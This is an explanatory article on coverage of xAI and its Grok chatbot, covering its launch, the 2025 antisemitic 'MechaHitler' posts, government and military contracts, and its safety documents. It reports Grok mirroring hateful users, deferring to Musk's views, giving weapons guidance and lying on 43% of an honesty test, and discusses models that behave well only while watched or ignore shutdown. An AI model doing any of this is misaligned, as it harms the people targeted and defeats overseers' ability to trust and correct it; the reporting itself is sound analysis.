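# Wired's coverage of xAI and the Grok controversies

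## The founding of xAI and the launch of Grok

Wired is an American magazine about technology and the people who make it. It started in 1993 as a chronicle of Silicon Valley, and Condé Nast bought it in 1998. Its eight editions reached 57 million people in early 2025, according to Newsday. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, announced the artificial intelligence company xAI in July 2023. The company's main product is Grok, which is both a family of language models (programs that produce text by predicting which words come next) and the chatbot that runs on them.

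Wired has covered xAI since the launch. Such coverage matters to AI safety because outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's safety from the company that sells it. The company picks the tests, decides which results to publish and explains its failures. Reporters can add documents and testimony that the company would not have volunteered. In June 2026, Wired obtained a court filing in which the US Justice Department defended xAI's gas turbines by arguing that they power AI for military operations. Karl Bode discussed the filing on the blog Techdirt. The descriptions of Wired's articles here come from other outlets' reports.

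### The launch of July 2023

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. The company announced its plans on 12 July on a website, which stated that its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". The site listed twelve men: Musk and eleven researchers and engineers, most of whom had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). One of the best known was Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a method of adjusting a neural network during training. In 2023 it was the most-cited paper in the field. The company also named an outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

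xAI was in part a response to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next year and later took some $13 billion from Microsoft, and Musk came to describe it as "effectively controlled by Microsoft". At an audio event on Twitter on 14 July, Musk said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, as McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*. Kyle Kosic, who had moved from OpenAI to xAI, argued for another competitor on safety grounds, saying that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities".

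The launch came at an awkward time for Musk, who had warned about AI for years, as Pastis (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. In March 2023 he had also signed an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival start-up Inflection AI, told Metz and McBride that it looked odd to sign a pause "while you're trying to accelerate your own effort". Musk responded that November in a post that Pringle (2023) quoted in *Meet Grok*: "I signed on to that letter knowing it was futile." This is consistent with launching xAI, since someone who thinks a pause is impossible may still prefer to be among the builders. But the same reasoning would justify any other company's entry into the race, so the case for xAI had to rest on its building something safer than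 its rivals did.

### Whether a curious AI would be safe

At the July event, Musk said xAI would build artificial general intelligence, a system able to understand or learn the tasks that humans can, and would make it "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. He argued that an AI whose main goal was to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because it would value whatever is interesting, and humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

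Musk preferred this to programming morality into a machine, because someone would have to choose whose morality to program. He also argued that a system that learns good conduct also learns its opposite, so a small disturbance might flip it to bad conduct. Engineers call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, a point-by-point summary of the event on the Scanalyst forum, records that xAI would therefore train its AI under a rule that let it say what it believed to be true. Musk considered it dangerous to teach an AI to lie or to be politically correct, though he expected criticism for the rule.

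The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the argument within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). The weak step is the last one, which assumes that an AI interested in humans would protect them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander wrote, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering as instructive as happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn enough about flourishing people and move on, or decide that crude simulations of people take fewer resources to study than real people do. It also might not share human ideas of what is interesting, since random noise scores higher than a human being on some mathematical measures of complexity.

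Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to build such a machine. Developers shape a model's goals by rewarding some behaviours and penalizing others, but many different goals fit the same rewards. Suppose a system in training explores jungles and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have acquired curiosity as Musk understands it. Its goal may instead be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could later achieve most easily by emptying the solar system. Alexander says every developer faces this problem, but Musk's plan also removes a safeguard, since an AI driven above all by curiosity has no reason to stop when told to, while one that follows orders can be curious or stop on request.

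Alexander agreed with Musk on one point, that it is uncomfortable for a company to fix one culture's values in a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make a similar concession in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AI companies do train their models to avoid giving offence, and that the results can be evasive or biased. They add that Musk's plan had already "publicly misfired", because Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025 when xAI wanted blunt honesty. That episode is good evidence that developers cannot steer a model precisely, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want, which was Musk's subject.

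The argument also has a plainer gap, because it concerns a machine far more capable than people, while xAI was about to sell a chatbot. Curiosity gives no guidance on whether a chatbot should insult a named person or alter someone's photograph, and a commitment to true statements doesn't rule out altering photographs. A truth-seeking chatbot also needs a source of information, and Grok's was to be Musk's own social network.

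Wired's first response to xAI was cool. Will Knight wrote a sceptical article on 12 July, in which he "outlines xAI's biggest challenges", according to the magazine's notes to a later podcast. In that podcast, *Elon Musk's Grand xAI Plans*, released on 20 July, Wired called the timing of the launch "odd", since Musk was already running five companies and one of them, Twitter, was losing business. Steven Levy, Wired's editor at large, joined the podcast to discuss xAI's mission. The conversation also covered ways the company might contribute to deep learning, the technique behind modern AI.

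### Grok and the @grok account

xAI released an early version of Grok to a limited number of US users in November 2023, and sold it on character. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", told people who hate humour to stay away, and said that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. The post was candid about the model's standing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, Grok-1 scored 73%, a little above the 70% of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and well below the 86.4% of GPT-4. Because xAI could not rule out that test questions had slipped into the training data, its staff also graded the models by hand on a recent Hungarian school examination in mathematics. Grok got 59% and GPT-4 got 68%.

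The post said less about safety. It admitted that Grok "can still generate false or contradictory information", listed resistance to manipulation among xAI's research interests, and said that the company would "work towards" safeguards against catastrophic misuse. It also mentioned a model card for Grok-1. A model card or system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. xAI described the Grok-1 card as a summary of technical details.

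Grok's link to Twitter, which Musk had by then renamed X, was the selling point that mattered most later. In a post that Fortune (2023) quoted, Musk called Grok's real-time access to X "a massive advantage over other models". He bundled the chatbot with a $16-a-month subscription to the network. An article in The Conversation warned at the launch that this access could bring X's biases into Grok and leave "much less filtering" of what went in and came out.

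For Grok's first sixteen months, users talked to it in private. On 7 March 2025, X gave it a public account, @grok, which anyone can call into a conversation by typing its name. The model then processes its system prompt, the user's question, the thread around it, and the results of a live search of X and the web. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the operator gives a model before it reads the user's message, and Grok's covers its tone and how it should treat contested subjects. The account posts Grok's answer under the question within seconds, with no outside check.

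People mostly use Grok to settle questions and disputes. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges from the Grok account's first three months. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, and 54% asked for information or a fact-check. Politics was the most common topic. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered more than a million posts from March to October 2025 and found users treating Grok as an arbiter in disputes over elections, wars and vaccines. Grok is not especially reliable in that role. Bobek and colleagues cite a finding that its verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time.

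Several features of this design lead to public errors. The same system prompt governs every reply, so one badly chosen line can change thousands of answers in an afternoon. The live input includes jokes, rumours and deliberate attempts to provoke bad replies. Grok's own posts can also become its input. In July 2025, for example, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about its own earlier outburst. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the company's statement.

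xAI publishes the prompts for the chatbot and the @grok account on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders can inspect part of how Grok works. But Willison noticed that the published history was missing a line that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts.

Bobek and colleagues found that the usual reply from @grok reaches few people, and Migliarini and colleagues found that it draws fewer likes and answers than human replies in the same thread. But a bad reply can spread if just one reader shares a screenshot. This complicates any comparison with other chatbots, whose worst answers mostly stay in private conversations. Grok's record may look worse than its rivals' partly because far more of it is public, which also makes it possible for reporters and researchers to study it.

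### The company since 2023

In March 2025 xAI bought X, the network that supplies Grok with data and on which Grok posts. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, at a valuation of $250 billion, and by the end of March all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left. The business was renamed SpaceXAI in July, and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump began to promote the term "super intelligence", as Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Musk wrote in March 2026 that xAI "was not built right first time around", and in July that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's, as quoted by Zimmermann (2026) in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. In August he reportedly told the staff of Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind". *Not 'Used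 to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) attributes that account to The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders. By November SpaceX was renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk had reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

### Musk's quarrel with Wired

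Musk's best-known attack on Wired was over a story about X, not xAI. In April 2024 the magazine reported that Musk was giving far-right activists in Brazil a platform on X in defiance of a court order. Musk replied that Wired had turned years ago into an "unreadable, far-left wing propaganda mouthpiece", and asked whether the article had cited anyone breaking the law. TheWrap recalled the exchange in February 2025, when Musk was running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Wired had put Musk or DOGE in twenty headlines in eighteen days, and TheWrap judged the coverage largely critical.

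Others have also questioned Wired's fairness. The conservative commentator Charlie Kirk accused the magazine of "doxxing" DOGE's young engineers, or publishing their personal details so that others could harass them. Jennifer Grygiel, a communications professor at Syracuse University, told Newsday that the charge did not fit people working for the government. Wired's editor, Katie Drummond, called the coverage "rigorously reported and fact-checked". Reviewers for AllSides, which rates the political slant of news outlets, found a heavy left-wing bias in Wired's short political pieces, though some thought its in-depth stories were better and more rounded. The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes the DOGE coverage as award-winning.

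Some of the criticism of Wired's tone is easy to believe. One article from February 2025 summed up Musk's performance in government as "Very bad. Embarrassing, honestly." The magazine also had a commercial reason to continue this coverage, having gained 62,500 new American subscribers in the first two weeks of that month. But these complaints concern Brazil and DOGE, and none of them disputes a fact in Wired's reporting on xAI. A slant in the choice of stories would not make a leaked document false, though it could mean that readers hear more about xAI's failures than its fixes, which is a good reason to read each story alongside the company's own account.

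## The antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the lost federal deal

### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

In mid-May 2025 the @grok account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. The phrase refers to a false claim that South Africa sponsors or organizes the killing of white farmers. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate. Grok replied that the genocide claim was "highly debated" and did not mention baseball. That month it also posted that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

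Grok also told users that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as "real and racially motivated", according to The Intercept. Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable, but xAI confirmed part of this one. On 15 May it announced that an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or how.

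Something similar had happened in February, when users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture". By xAI's own account, one person in each case had changed what Grok told the public about politics, and the company had caught it only afterwards. xAI's promises in May were supposed to prevent this from happening again.

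### The events of July

Musk had a different complaint, that Grok's answers kept contradicting his views. In June it answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this is correct, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

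On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the weekend the company added lines to the published system prompt instructing Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them well.

Swindle recounts in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* that the technology site Gizmodo was reporting strange replies from Grok by Sunday 6 July. One user asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and slipped subversive themes into films. Grok answered yes, pointed to Jewish executives and linked their numbers to "progressive ideologies" on screen. When users asked about Musk's alleged links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok replied in the first person, as though it were Musk.

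The worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok claimed to recognize the account's owner in a screenshot of a video and said of the surname "every damn time", a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. The identification was almost certainly wrong, since NPR found what appears to be the same video, posted on TikTok in 2021. Another user then asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", and when someone asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robotic Hitler in a 1992 video game, while neo-Nazi accounts urged it to recommend a second Holocaust.

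That afternoon Grok's text replies stopped, and xAI deleted many of the posts. xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt, according to NPR. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". The same day, xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, without a system card. On the night of 11 to 12 July, the company apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and published a technical explanation.

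### xAI's explanation and the record

xAI blamed the code around the language model and not the model itself. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the main steps:

- At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated "an upstream code path", meaning software that does its work before the model writes a reply.
- The update brought back "deprecated" instructions, ones that xAI had retired, about how Grok should interpret users' posts.
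- Staff noticed bad replies the next morning. They ran ablations, which means taking out parts of the instructions to find out which parts cause the behaviour.
- They traced it to three passages. Grok was to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post in its response, and to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".
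- The update ran for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account.

xAI said that these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values", and to reinforce whatever leanings it found in a thread, hate speech included. This is plausible. Since the thread is part of Grok's input, an instruction to match its tone will have Grok write like a neo-Nazi among neo-Nazis.

The times match the public record. Sixteen hours after 11 pm Pacific is 6 pm Eastern the next day, which is about when Czopek says Grok first disavowed its posts. The explanation also accounts for the sudden jump in severity on 8 July and for the posts getting worse as extremists joined in. One of the blamed lines is missing from the prompt history on GitHub because the retired instructions reached Grok by another route. But that means xAI's May promise covered only some of the instructions Grok was following, and readers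 of the published prompts had no way to tell.

The retired instructions cannot have caused the Hollywood reply, because Gizmodo reported it on Sunday and the update went live late on Monday. The most likely cause is the weekend's change to the published prompt, which xAI made separately and on purpose. The order of events suggests this but doesn't prove it, since Grok had already cast doubt on the Holocaust in May, before either change. xAI could have settled the matter by publishing its ablations, which would show how Grok behaved with and without each line, but it gave only its conclusion.

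xAI evidently did not blame the published line. After the apology, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* quoted prompts that again told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, now on condition of "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The prompts also added X users to the media as sources whose opinions Grok should presume biased. Keeping the line was reasonable if xAI's experiments were sound, but it pushes Grok in the same direction as the retired instruction about offending people, which xAI did blame. The trouble also continued after the faulty update, which by xAI's timetable ended on 8 July. On 9 July a user asked Grok 4 a loaded question, requesting one word for the group most responsible for mass migration to the West, and it answered "Jews".

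Musk's description of Grok as "too compliant" fits the replies that neo-Nazis coaxed out of it, but not the remark about the Steinberg surname, which Grok seems to have volunteered. Engadget notes that other Nazi references also came without prompting. Musk's description also puts much of the blame on users, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay praised Hitler within a day of its release on Twitter and the company cited a "co-ordinated effort by some users". xAI's technical account reflects worse on the company than Musk's did, because it implies that Grok was following instructions when it copied hateful users.

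The speed with which the staff found the lines they blamed may be the most useful detail in that account. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts", so a developer can't predict what a new line will do just by reading it and has to test it. xAI did so within four days of the posts, and could have used the same method before them. A few hundred hostile test questions on the evening of 7 July might have been enough to reveal the problem.

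### Wired's report on the GSA

The posts may have lost xAI a deal with the US government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges federal purchasing, had agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that federal agencies could use their AI tools for $1 or less. In mid-August, Wired reported that xAI was meant to be part of the same arrangement but had dropped out at the last moment. It based this on internal emails and interviews with unnamed people who knew about the talks.

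In early June, GSA leaders met xAI's team for two hours "to see what opportunities may exist for automation and streamlining", according to one email. The leaders came out keen. "We kept saying, 'Are you sure?'", an employee told Wired, as quoted in The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract*. xAI then gained a place on the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers, which allowed agencies to buy Grok through a reseller. The posts of 8 July did not put the leaders off at first. The following week, according to the same employee, they were asking "Where are we on Grok?", and their staff wondered whether they read newspapers. Shortly before the announcement, staff were told to remove Grok from the offering, according to Landymore's *Grok's "MechaHitler" Meltdown Reportedly Cost xAI a Massive Government Contract*.

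Wired's explanation for that order is the least supported part of its report. Two GSA workers told the magazine they believed the antisemitic posts were the reason. No official confirmed this, and neither did the emails, as other outlets describe them.

Other reporting supports the rest. A source told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the meeting took place on 4 June without Musk. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* also describes an xAI service agreement on the website of the reseller Carahsoft, with "GSA Approved 6.26.25" in the file. Carahsoft had since removed its federal listing for xAI. The GSA replied that the absence of a model "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

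There are other possible reasons for the order. Musk's public quarrel with Trump in early June, which might have made a GSA official reluctant to be seen rewarding him, is a poor explanation because the approval of 26 June came after the quarrel and the reversal came weeks later. Another possible reason is that the GSA had not finished its own tests. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, said in August that the agency would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and then take them to a safety board. This does not really conflict with what the two workers believed, because the posts gave the testers an obvious reason to be slow.

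xAI lost little money, as heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract* points out, since the price was a token one. It lost a chance to get federal employees used to Grok while they were getting used to ChatGPT.

### The Pentagon contract and the later GSA deal

The Pentagon showed no hesitation in public. On 14 July, six days after the posts, xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and its place on the GSA schedule (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received similar contracts. Such a deal takes longer than six days to arrange, so officials had probably chosen xAI before Grok praised Hitler, but they could have postponed it. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the department how the award had come about. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding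 $200 Million Contract* (2025) cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere", when other companies had been under consideration for months.

The GSA's refusal, if it was one, lasted less than two months after the August announcements. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, Wired later reported that the White House had pushed the agency to restore Grok. On 25 September 2025 the GSA announced that agencies could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 each until March 2027, its longest AI agreement yet. An official told FedScoop that the agency's safety team had first tried to reproduce the July failures, looked for their root cause and tested for systematic bias. The office that reviewed the results decided that Grok 4 was within the team's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*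 (2025). More than thirty advocacy groups had asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of government. The GSA's tests answer their concerns better than xAI's apology did, though the public has only an unnamed official's summary of the results.

Some GSA staff remained unconvinced about Grok. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available on USAi, a GSA platform where federal employees can try AI systems, but Grok was not. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* reported that this was largely because of safety concerns. Managers had told GSA officials to put xAI's logo on the site, but the model was still missing. Futurism, summarizing the Journal, wrote that the GSA considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. Musk had described the same problem seven months earlier and said xAI was fixing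 it.

Grok has nonetheless moved further into government. The GSA still listed it at $0.42 in June 2026. In December 2025 the Pentagon agreed to add it to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, with the rollout planned for early 2026. In its announcement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, the department promised staff "real‑time global insights from the X platform", the same live feed that had helped to produce MechaHitler. The Pentagon and xAI also reached a deal on classified systems in February 2026, according to an Axios report cited in a March 2026 letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office asked how the department would handle the security risks.

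The GenAI.mil version, for sensitive but unclassified work, arrived late, on 31 August 2026. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, said the platform already had 1.7 million users. Grok had fewer rivals by then. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that the department had quarrelled with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance, and that in February Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A judge ruled in late August that the department had unlawfully labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

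### The gas turbines near Memphis

The fullest public description of how the military uses Grok came out of a dispute over air pollution. xAI runs gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data centre just across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under the Clean Air Act in April 2026, arguing that the turbines needed permits and pollution controls. The NAACP counted 57 turbines by June, up from 27 in February, according to Mississippi Free Press (2026). Mississippi's environmental agency had decided that temporary turbines did not need permits.

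On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit. Wired obtained the filing, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) relays Wired's report. Government lawyers argued that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by seeking to cut off power to AI that supports military operations. They added that Grok was one of only four AI models in use on Secret and Top-Secret networks. The filing was public, and *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) linked to a copy on the department's website, so Wired's contribution here was to draw attention to it.

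In a supporting declaration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security" and wrote that it had "enabled U.S. forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" against as many targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reported that Grok was used to fire thousands of missiles, which goes further than Stanley's words. "Enabled" could mean that Grok proposed targets or that it sorted paperwork. xAI has since told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The government and xAI both had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, because they wanted the turbines to keep running. When the Pentagon launched Grok on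 GenAI.mil eleven weeks after the filing, it gave market research and supply chains as examples of use.

Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, told the Associated Press that the security argument was a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies". Even if Stanley's declaration is true, it shows only that the data centre needs electricity, not that the electricity has to come from turbines without permits.

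On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the Clean Air Act lets the government join a citizens' lawsuit but not end it, and she called the national security rationale irrelevant to the request, Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. Four days later, the government filed a new claim asking her to declare that it does have the power to end such a lawsuit. On 30 October she also denied xAI's motion to dismiss, rejecting, among other arguments, its claim that the turbines count as "mobile sources". The case is going ahead, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, and whether xAI broke the law is still undecided.

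## The safety documents xAI did not publish, and those it published later

### The promise in Seoul

More than a year before the Pentagon contract, xAI promised to tell the public what its models could do and how it judged their risks. It made this promise around the time of the May 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, when it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers in signing up to the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

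The companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before release. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk and hold back any model they could not keep below them. They also agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses, according to the full text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Before the next summit, in France, each company would publish a safety framework, which is a written policy on which risks it tests for and what results would stop a release.

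xAI had only a draft ready in time. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February, concentrated on requests that carried a real risk of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The finished version took another six months.

The Seoul pledges set no deadline for reporting on individual models, and they let a company withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Releasing a model without a system card therefore didn't clearly break the pledges, though it is hard to reconcile with the promise to report capabilities and limits.

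### Grok 4 without a system card

Musk unveiled Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July 2025, the day after the MechaHitler posts. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes a demonstration where the model solved an advanced maths problem and forecast the winner of baseball's World Series. xAI published no system card. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company did not reply when Fortune asked whether a card existed or would follow.

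Wired does not seem to have broken this story. Fortune questioned xAI. In Futurism's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, Al-Sibai credits TechCrunch with noticing that safety researchers at rival companies were protesting.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major laboratories. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with weak safeguards, at least sometimes needed a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around them.

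Both men work for competitors, and Barak said he had hesitated to post for that reason. But anyone could check their main complaint, that xAI had published no card. Marks also admitted that Google and OpenAI "have issues", since they had released models before the cards were ready. He went beyond what he could know when he wrote that other companies do something to assess safety before release and "xAI does not".

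Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results. His reply may well have been accurate, but outsiders still could not answer Marks's questions about what xAI had tested, whether it had done so properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that on launch day, some users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and saw it search X for Musk's statements, then answer accordingly. xAI confirmed the behaviour. In the statement that Nolan quotes, it explained that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, because xAI had made it, looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company".

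xAI's fix was to change the system prompt again. The new prompt instructed Grok to "trust your own knowledge and values" and to avoid searching X or the web in such cases, and xAI later added "even when asked", as Willison recorded. This stops the search but does not remove whatever in Grok's training led it to treat its owner's opinions as its own.

### The model card of August 2025

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It runs to seven pages of text and gives some support to Hendrycks, because it reports a range of tests for dangerous capabilities. It does not give their dates, so it cannot settle whether xAI ran them before the launch. Nor does it mention the searches for Musk's views.

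The card measures honesty with MASK, a test designed to separate lying from being wrong. For each of 1,000 questions, the tester puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful. The tester then asks about the same fact neutrally in a separate conversation, to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. In one item, the model is assigned to promote the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that answers yes to the tourist and no to the neutral question has lied, while one that answers yes both times is only mistaken.

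Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions in the MASK benchmark. The framework that xAI (2025) published on the same day allowed the company to release any model that lied on less than half of them, so Grok 4 passed. The other answers were not all honest, because MASK doesn't count refusals or evasions as lies. xAI had already used the system prompt to tell Grok to be honest, and found that this lowered the rate.

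The biology results were more alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems in a virus laboratory, and human experts score 22.1% on it. With safeguards off, the version of Grok 4 for software developers scored 60% on the questions that need no images, and the consumer version scored 71%. Grok 4 also beat experts, by a smaller margin, at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. xAI pointed out that such scores measure knowledge that could help someone build a weapon but do not by themselves show a greater risk. It still added filters to all its products to block detailed help with the critical steps in making biological or chemical weapons.

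The results did show a need for more safeguards, which was Marks's last question. xAI reported that with the safeguards on, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of plainly harmful requests, even under jailbreaks. It did worse when it could use tools and act in several steps, completing 14% of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm test.

An outside check did not match the 1%. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, found that about a week after the card appeared, Grok 4 still answered a direct request for how to make the nerve agent sarin, though it stopped soon afterwards. The site also reported that the card's first version had named the UK AI Security Institute as the outside tester of Grok's hacking skills. xAI removed the name within two days without announcing it or changing the card's date, but kept the claim that outside testing had found those skills weaker than a human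 professional's.

### What MASK can and cannot measure

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* mainly criticizes the use of MASK, an honesty test, to measure the risk of loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The post argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". Researchers who worry about such a catastrophe fear a model with its own goals that behaves well while people are watching, so that they will trust it and give it more power. That model would deliberately pass an honesty test. MASK mostly detects whether a model will say false things when its instructions push it to.

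The author adds that a limit of 50% would be far too high even if MASK measured the right thing. The score would also become less informative if a company trained its models to do well on it.

The author reported that xAI had not replied and that nobody else had disagreed. Still, xAI's use of MASK is partly defensible. MASK is public, so outsiders can repeat the test, and a model that lies readily under pressure is harder to supervise whatever its goals are. AI Lab Watch concedes that no existing benchmark gives much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, so a better test would not have solved xAI's problem. xAI later made a similar admission in its December framework, writing that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. These points support publishing a MASK score, but not treating a score below 50% as grounds for release.

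The references in xAI's card list Hendrycks as a co-author of MASK, AgentHarm and the virology test. His expertise is a good reason for xAI to ask his advice, but the company judged its model largely with tests that its own adviser had helped to write.

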